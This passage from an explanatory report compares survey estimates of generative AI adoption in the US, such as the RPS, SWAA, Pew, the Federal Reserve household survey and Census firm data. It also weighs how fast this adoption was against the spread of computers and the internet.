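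The original figures can be compared with other answers to the old question order. Under that order, overall adoption would have gone from 39.4 percent in August 2024 to about 49 percent a year later, again a rise of about ten points.

The mistake is easy to make because the old figures are still cited, often with no version given. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, for instance, cites Bick, Blandin and Deming for a rate of 39.6 percent in late 2024. That is the pooled figure from before the correction, and measuring growth from it to the tracker's later figures overstates the increase by about six points.

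## How the rates compare with other measurements

If people who take paid online surveys use generative AI more than others of the same age, education and occupation, the August 2024 rates are too high. Bick and colleagues raise this objection in the February 2025 revision.

Internet access is only a small part of the problem. In 2022, 96.8 percent of people aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. Even if none of the remaining 3.2 percent used generative AI, excluding them would have raised the original overall adoption rate of 39.4 percent by only about 1.3 points.

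### A second online survey

Bick, Blandin and Deming first responded by adding their questions to a different survey in December 2024. The Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA) is a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 that uses another commercial provider. They weighted the answers using the RPS method because the SWAA's own weights implied that only 59 percent of the population was employed, compared with 75.7 percent in the CPS.

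The table shows the rates from the February 2025 revision, before any correction for the awareness question. Overall use and use outside work are percentages of all respondents, and the other rates are percentages of employed respondents.

| Percent | RPS, August and November 2024 pooled | SWAA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall adoption | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Work adoption | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Use outside work | 33.7 | 35.5 |
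| Weekly work use | 22.9 | 23.8 |
| Daily work use | 9.0 | 6.6 |

The RPS and SWAA agree closely except on daily work use, and timing may explain most of that difference. In the November RPS alone, daily work use was about 7.6 percent before the correction, close enough to the SWAA figure that the gap could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the rates are not peculiar to the Qualtrics panel. It is much weaker evidence against a bias shared by online panels in general, since the SWAA also uses one. Before weighting, both surveys also had far too many unemployed people, with 8.0 percent in the RPS and 9.7 percent in the SWAA, compared with about 3 percent in the CPS. The two surveys may well attract similar kinds of people.

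Surveys that use the same questions also share any faults in those questions. The awareness question caused the uncorrected RPS to understate overall use by five or six percentage points. The SWAA still agreed with it, presumably because its respondents answered the same question.

It is unclear whether the two surveys still agree after the correction. In the appendix to the published article, Bick and colleagues put the share of respondents using ChatGPT at 32.3 percent in the pooled 2024 RPS and 34.1 percent in the SWAA. They don't mention an awareness correction when they describe the SWAA weights, but they probably made one, because otherwise 84 percent of the SWAA's generative AI users would have used ChatGPT, compared with about 71 percent in the RPS. If they corrected both surveys in the same way, the continued agreement adds no new evidence. If they corrected only the RPS, its overall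 rate is now about five points above the SWAA's.

### Pew's survey of ChatGPT use

The second comparison uses a better sample, from the Pew Research Center, which recruits people by drawing postal addresses at random. Its February 2024 survey included people without internet access and found that 23 percent of all US adults had ever used ChatGPT. Few people over 65 had used it, so the figure for ages 18 to 64 was higher, at 27 percent. In the February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues compare the 27 percent with 29 percent in the pooled RPS, although their own list of products gives 28.1 percent.

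The match is less informative than it looks, because the surveys differ in two ways that partly cancel out. Pew's count of everyone who had ever tried ChatGPT should be higher than a count of current users, but Pew also asked six to nine months earlier, which should lower its figure.

Pew's figure for all adults rose by five points in the seven months before February 2024, which allows a rough adjustment for the dates. At that pace, about 33 percent of people aged 18 to 64 would have tried ChatGPT by the autumn. The RPS figure of 28 or 29 percent would then be lower, as one would expect if some people had tried it and stopped.

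The corrected figure of 32.3 percent is barely high enough to include them. Adoption may have sped up during 2024, which would resolve the conflict, but Pew's survey supports the original rates better than the corrected ones.

Bick and colleagues also cite a YouGov survey from April 2024, in which 18 percent of US adults used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 19 percent in the RPS. That survey was also online, so the same objection applies.

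### An independent estimate from November 2024

*Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, provides an estimate from the same months as the RPS, using a different questionnaire. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,370 adults online in November 2024 and estimated that 47 percent of US adults had ever used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and that 40 percent had used ChatGPT itself.

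Rethink Priorities' 47 percent is close to the corrected RPS rate for the same month, 46.3 percent of adults aged 18 to 64, but it counts past users and includes people over 65, who use these tools less. About 44 percent of adults in its survey reported some use in a typical week. That falls to 29 percent without those who reported less than an hour, which could mean only occasional use. The corrected RPS rate for overall use in the previous week, 38.2 percent in November 2024, falls within this very wide range.

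Rethink Priorities warns that its own sample may overrepresent heavy technology users. Only 1.1 percent of its respondents used the internet less than several times a week, compared with 6.1 percent of the population in Pew's data. Among its employed respondents, 66 percent of those who worked remotely had used a large language model, compared with 50 percent of those who did not. A panel with too many remote workers would therefore overstate AI use even if its age and education shares matched the population's. The RPS does not seem to have this problem, since Bick and colleagues report that its work-from-home rates match those in several government surveys.

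### The Federal Reserve's household survey

The Federal Reserve Board ran a stronger test in October 2025, when it asked a random sample of 12,934 adults a nearly identical question (Federal Reserve, 2026). The sample came from a panel that the research firm Ipsos recruits by drawing addresses at random. Ipsos gives a device and an internet connection to members who lack them.

The questionnaire, printed in the appendixes to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), repeats the RPS definition of generative AI and the same three examples. It then asks people who worked in the past month, "Did you use Generative AI at your job last month?" and tells them not to count AI results in search engines.

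The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* found that 25 percent of workers reported using generative AI in a given month. In the November 2025 RPS, the work adoption rate was 40.7 percent of employed adults. For the same month, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives weekly work use of 35.2 percent. The weekly rate in the RPS is therefore higher than the Federal Reserve's monthly rate.

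Most of the obvious explanations account for too little of the difference between the rates. The Federal Reserve included workers over 64, but even among workers aged 30 to 44, who had the highest use, the rate was only 31 percent. Respondents also had little reason to save time by answering no, because a no let them skip just one question.

The instruction about search engines could matter more, because RPS respondents can count the AI answers that appear above search results. But it would explain the whole gap only if nearly three in ten of the RPS's weekly work users used no generative AI except those answers.

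Only 4.1 percent of the people originally approached for the Federal Reserve's survey completed it. The Federal Reserve cautions that these respondents may be more comfortable with technology than average. If so, its 25 percent estimate is too high, and the gap between it and the higher RPS estimate is even harder to explain.

Figures on employer encouragement point the same way. In the original version of the paper, Bick and colleagues report that 27 percent of workers in August 2024 said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. More than a year later, the Federal Reserve found only 19 percent, though it offered "neither agree nor disagree" as an answer, which may have drawn some people away from agreeing.

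The RPS probably overstates use at work, but it is hard to tell by how much. If it overstated use in August 2024 by the same proportion as in late 2025, the corrected work adoption rate of 33.3 percent would fall to about 20 percent. That figure is only an illustration, because the bias may have changed between those dates and some of the gap surely comes from the wording. The Federal Reserve's survey can't be used to check the RPS's figures for use outside work.

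### Why firms report much less use than workers

The Census Bureau's figures for businesses look even further from the RPS rates. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.7 percent of US firms used AI in September 2023 and 5.4 percent in late February 2024. (Bick and colleagues date the first figure to December.) These figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks.

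The share of firms that use AI and the share of workers who use it are different quantities, so both can be correct even when they differ. Suppose there are ten firms, nine with two workers each and one with 82. If only the large firm uses AI, and 25 of its workers use it, then 10 percent of firms use AI, 82 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 25 percent of workers use it themselves.

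Most US workers are likewise employed by a small share of firms. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms but have only 27 percent of workers, while the 0.9 percent of firms with 250 or more employees have 56 percent. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

But firm size explains only a little of the early gap. Bonney and colleagues also calculated that the share of workers at firms using AI rose from about 4.5 percent to nearly 9 percent over the same months. If the firms' answers covered all of their staff's AI use, no more than 9 percent of workers could have been using AI on the job in February 2024. The RPS estimate for six months later was 28.0 percent in the original version of the paper.

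Part of the remaining difference comes from the wording. The Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The owner of a plumbing company whose office manager drafts emails with ChatGPT could reasonably answer no. Bonney and colleagues acknowledge that firms may not report incidental use.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question to cover use in "any of its business functions". The share of firms reporting use rose from just under 10 percent in September to about 18 percent by the end of the year. Among manufacturers, it more than doubled when the wording changed.

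Another explanation, which Bick and colleagues offer in the original version, is that workers use generative AI even at firms that have not officially adopted it. Some certainly do, but the paper's data suggest that most users had their employer's encouragement. Among the 27 percent of workers whose employer encouraged the use of generative AI, 82.9 percent used it, compared with 7.1 percent of the rest, so encouraged workers made up about four-fifths of all work users. It seems more likely that many firms welcomed the technology without counting it as part of how they produced goods or services.

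By late 2025 the surveys had moved closer together, although each still measured something different:

| Survey | Month | What it measures | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | December 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18 |
| Federal Reserve household survey | October 2025 | Workers who used generative AI at work in the past month | 25 |
| RPS | November 2025 | Employed adults who use generative AI for work | 41 |
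| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers at firms that use large language models | 54 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers at firms that use any AI | 78 |

All the figures except the household survey's come from Allen, who took the last two from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives. In early 2024 the Census Bureau's firm rate was about a sixth of the corrected RPS work rate for August of that year, and by the end of 2025 it was a little under half. Much of that narrowing comes from the new question, so the trend in the gap is hard to interpret.

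Allen thinks the figures probably vary mainly because the surveys differ in who or what they count. He recommends the Census Bureau's survey for the share of firms using AI, the RPS for the share of workers using generative AI, and the executives' answers as an upper bound on access to AI at work. His note came out in April 2026, a month before the household survey results, which make the RPS a less obvious choice for measuring the share of workers.

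*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that firm adoption in the Census Bureau's data kept rising from then until at least mid-2026. It adds that other surveys find shallow use even where many firms report using AI.

### Computers and the internet

To judge whether adoption was fast, Bick and colleagues count the years since each technology's first mass-market product. They start the count for computers with the IBM PC in August 1981, for the internet with its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and for generative AI with ChatGPT in November 2022.

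| Technology and survey date | Years since start | Overall use (percent) | Use at work (percent of workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, October 1984 | 3 | about 20 | 25 |
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | about 20 | not measured |
| Generative AI, August 2024 (original version) | 2 | 39.4 | 28.0 |
| Generative AI, August and November 2024 (published article) | 2 | 45 | about 32 |

The computer figures come from the CPS, which in 1984 asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The question covers any computer, including a terminal connected to a mainframe, so some of the 25 percent were using technology much older than the IBM PC.

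The early internet figures are rougher because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) estimated them from the subscriber records of regulators and service providers. They also cover people of all ages, including small children, which probably makes internet adoption look somewhat slower than it was among adults aged 18 to 64. The CPS did not measure internet use until 2001, when its figures were close to the ITU's.

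Generative AI's overall lead is large enough to remain despite these problems. Its lead at work is less secure, and Bick and colleagues have changed how they describe it. In the February 2025 revision, they wrote that work adoption had been "as fast as" that of the PC, comparing 26.5 percent after two years with 25 percent after three. In the published article, they call it "faster". The figures for computers had not changed, but the awareness correction had raised the rate for generative AI to about 32 percent.

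The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for computers. Three popular home computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, computers took seven years to reach 25 percent of workers, which makes generative AI look much faster. Bick and colleagues preferred 1981, when the IBM PC came out, because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The 1981 date is more cautious because it makes computer adoption look faster.

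In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the RPS work adoption rate was 40.7 percent. Computers, counted from 1981, had reached only 25 percent after three years, in 1984. But the Federal Reserve's household survey also gives 25 percent for generative AI. If that survey is more accurate, generative AI spread through workplaces about as fast as computers did after 1981, and faster only if computers are counted from 1977.

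Outside work, 34 percent of adults used generative AI in the pooled 2024 data of the February 2025 revision, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984. Cost explains much of the difference. Households had to buy an expensive computer, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, but ChatGPT had a free version that ran on devices people already owned.

Cost also affects the comparison of adoption at work. When a worker used a computer in 1984, the employer had usually paid for it, presumably expecting it to be worth the money. A worker in 2024 could count as a user after typing a few questions into a free website. Bick and colleagues therefore caution that similar adoption rates at work do not mean the two technologies were equally useful.
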